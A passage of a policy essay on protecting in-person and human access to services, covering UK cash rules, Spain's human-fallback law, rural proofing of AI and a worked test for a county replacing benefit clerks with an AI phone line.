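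Coverage was already this good for years before the rules took effect, so the law does not explain all of it. Cash is also cheaper to provide than help with an account, since a machine or a shop can hand out cash, whereas a widow closing her husband's account may need a person. But the rules seem to have sped up the opening of shared "banking hubs", where customers of any big bank can use a counter and meet someone from their own bank. Which? reports that only four hubs opened in 2021 and 2022, while banks closed almost 1,400 branches. The FCA's *Communities use rules to successfully maintain access to cash* reports that 121 opened in the first year of the rules, 20 of them after local people had asked for a review. Cash Access UK, which the big banks fund to run the hubs, now has 237, which together with about 140 deposit points serve nearly a million customers a month.

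Banks must provide the cash services, but they offer the banking in the hubs voluntarily. In November 2026 the UK government's *Access to Banking Services*, an independent review led by Richard Lloyd, concluded that this voluntary provision was not enough. More than three million adults regularly rely on in-person banking. By some estimates, around 40% of consumers had been unable to reach a local service after cutbacks, and nearly one in five of those could not do the banking they needed to. Lloyd recommended that large banks be legally required to find and fill gaps, after consulting councils and charities. The government accepted the main recommendation on the day of publication but has not yet decided what counts as reasonable access. The history of the post offices suggests that the definition should cover opening hours and what people can do there, as well as distance.

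### A right to reach a person

Human fallback laws protect customers' ability to reach a person by phone, much as distance rules protect access to counters. Spain's Law 10/2025, published in the Boletín Oficial del Estado (2025), bans companies from using answering machines or similar systems as their only customer service. A customer dealing with a chatbot must be able to ask for a person from the main menu, at any point in the conversation. The company must answer 95% of these requests within three minutes, on average, and may not cut callers off because the wait is long. It also bears the burden of proving that it complied. The law covers utilities, transport and postal services, and most large companies, while banks and phone companies follow their own sector's rules first.

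The three-minute limit is the most useful part because it forces companies to employ enough staff. Indiana's call centre shows that a phone number is of little use without them. Callers to the US Social Security line still waited more than seven minutes on average after it improved in 2025, so it would almost certainly have failed to meet the Spanish limit.

Benefit claimants may not gain much from the law. It applies to Spain's central government, but only to products and services that people pay for, so it probably doesn't cover pension or disability claims. The law also doesn't require any office to stay open. A company with premises must accept complaints there (Clifford Chance, 2026), but it can close the premises. A December 2025 amendment bars Catalonia's own public offices from requiring an appointment for in-person service (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2025).

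Companies have until 28 December 2026 to comply with the Spanish law, according to Kiwa's *Ley 10/2025 de Servicios de Atención a la Clientela*, so nobody yet knows how well the law works or what it costs.

European Union law gives people a right to human intervention when a fully automated decision seriously affects them, and newer EU rules give a similar right to people buying financial services online. A benefits claimant could use the first right to contest an automated refusal, but not to get help filling in the form. In the United States, the Keep Call Centers in America Act, a bill that two senators introduced in July 2025, would let customers ask a company's AI agent to transfer them to a person in the country. The bill targets businesses and aims to keep call-centre jobs in America, so it would do little for someone phoning a benefits office.

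### Checking before buying

Rural proofing costs much less than any of these, since it needs officials' time and not a yearly subsidy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Making Rural Communities Visible in Artificial Intelligence Through Rural Proofing* proposes it for health and social programmes in Kansas. Three state agencies would list every AI system that affects eligibility, benefits or care. Before buying, renewing or expanding a high-impact system, they would ask four things:

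- Does the tool work reliably in rural settings?
- Is there enough rural data to check that it does?
- Does it mistake low use of a service for low need?
- Does it add work in places short of staff, broadband or transport?

The third question is about the error that is hardest to spot. If few people in a remote township claim a benefit because the office is an hour away, software trained on past claims may predict that few people there need it, and the township may get even less help. Suppliers would also have to disclose how their tools perform in rural places and when a person reviews the results.

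The rest of the plan would give the state's AI task force responsibility for rural issues, hold regular listening sessions, publish the method for other states and teach residents about AI. The memo distinguishes consultation, in which agencies ask people what they think, from "co-governance", in which rural people have real influence over the decision. It does not specify what form that influence would take, but one option would be to let a county veto the closure of its own office.

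The proposal is untested, and experience with rural proofing elsewhere is not very encouraging. England has asked its departments to rural-proof policies since 2000, and Northern Ireland made considering rural needs a legal duty in 2016. A House of Lords committee found in 2018 that English departments did it unevenly. One likely reason is that officials can meet a duty to consider something just by writing a paragraph about it. The British cash rules set a maximum distance and name a body that must act when a place falls outside it, and a check on AI would probably need both.

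### A test for one county

Suppose a county wants to replace its five-clerk benefits office with an AI phone line. It can borrow from each of these safeguards. The county's figures below are invented.

#### Before the line opens

The county first needs a year of records from before any staff cuts. Otherwise it could end up comparing the AI line with an office it had already run down. The most important records are how many people got what they came for, how long it took, how many calls went unanswered, and how many claims and renewals succeeded each month. The county should break these down by age, disability and distance from the office. It should also survey residents who qualify for benefits but never made contact and, for comparison, choose several similar counties that are keeping their offices.

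#### The pilot

The line then runs alongside the office for at least a year, with all five clerks kept on, so that everyone with a yearly renewal goes through one during the pilot. In Indiana, the neediest people dropped out at renewal. During the pilot, nobody should lose a benefit over a missed call or a missing document until a clerk has checked the case.

If callers can choose between the AI line and the clerks, the confident ones will choose the AI line and make it look better than it is. The county can avoid this by sending every caller to the AI first in alternate weeks, while letting them ask for a clerk at any point.

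#### How many callers must succeed unaided

Thirty days later, the county asks a random sample of these callers whether they got what they needed without a clerk, a second call or help from a relative. Asking about relatives matters because, according to Lloyd's review, informal help from family and friends hides how many people cannot use a service alone. A clerk should also recheck some of the cases the line settled, since callers may not know that an answer was wrong.

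The share of requests the line must settle depends on how many clerks the county plans to keep. The five clerks handle 10,000 requests a year, or 2,000 each. If two stay, they can handle 4,000, so the line must settle at least 60%. But software tends to settle the easy requests. If the rest take 50% longer than average, two clerks can handle only about 2,667, and the line must settle 73%.

| Clerks kept | Share the line must settle, if all requests take equally long | Share if the remaining requests take 50% longer |
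|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 47% |
| 3 | 40% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 73% |
| 1 | 80% | 87% |

With a sample of 400 callers, the result could be off by about four points either way, so a county that wants to keep two clerks should look for at least 78%. It should check older and disabled callers separately. If it has too few of them to judge, it can pool results with neighbouring counties that use the same system.

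#### When to bring staff back

The county should set the trigger before it signs the contract. In the first year of Indiana's system, food aid enrolment fell by 15%. If 100 claims and renewals normally succeed each month in the county, a similar fall would mean 15 fewer. The monthly number would vary by about ten through chance alone (√100), so one bad month shows little. Over a quarter, the county would expect 300 successes, give or take 17. If the trigger is 265 or fewer, chance alone would set it off about once in ten years, while a 15% fall would set it off in about three out of every four quarters. If the comparison counties see a similar fall, the cause is probably something other than the new system.

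People can go hungry in three months, so the county also needs faster warnings. It should send clerks back to the phones at once if more than 5% of the callers who ask for a person wait longer than three minutes, or if unprocessed documents pile up for two weeks.

None of this works if the clerks have found other jobs and the building has a new tenant. The county could let staff numbers fall one clerk at a time, and keep the lease and a reserve from the saved wages for two years.

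### Cost, outdated services and delay

The most obvious objection is cost. Lloyd's review accepts that bank customers ultimately pay for branches, and the Essential Air Service subsidy grew by almost a third without buying more flights. Some places will be too expensive to serve in person, and a limit on spending per user, like the one Congress applies to some air routes, is a fair way to decide which. But in the invented county, keeping two clerks still saves three salaries, and closing an office also has costs outside the operator's budget. Deshpande and Li estimate that, for the Social Security closures, those costs far exceeded the savings.

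A protected service may also outlive its purpose. Britain would have wasted a lot of money if it had kept every bank branch open since 2015, because most customers now bank by phone. Scottish Financial News' *Treasury launches independent banking review with October deadline for branch closure probe* reports 6,719 closures since then. The cash rules avoided this waste by protecting access to cash rather than particular branches. They can also change with demand, and the FCA expected to begin reviewing them in the last quarter of 2026, according to Financial Institutions News. But some services need protection for longer than their critics expect. LINK found that cash users are overwhelmingly likely to be poor, digitally excluded or over 65, so the need will not end with the oldest customers. Where digital skills are the only obstacle, paying older people to switch to digital banking, as economists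 have proposed for American savers, may be cheaper than keeping a bank counter open.

The objection about delay is strongest where people have no service at all. A township that has never had a benefits office should not have to wait through a year of record-keeping and a year-long pilot to get a useful phone line. The full test should therefore apply only where AI replaces an existing service. Where AI fills a gap, it needs only the accuracy checks and a way to reach a person. Even in the county with five clerks, callers can use the AI line from the first day of the pilot, and only the job cuts have to wait. The county can skip the first year if it already has good records.

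Treating the two cases differently creates a loophole. An agency could leave clerks' posts empty until the office hardly opens, then present the AI line as filling a gap. The law could prevent this by counting an AI line as a replacement wherever the place had a staffed office at any time in, say, the previous five years.
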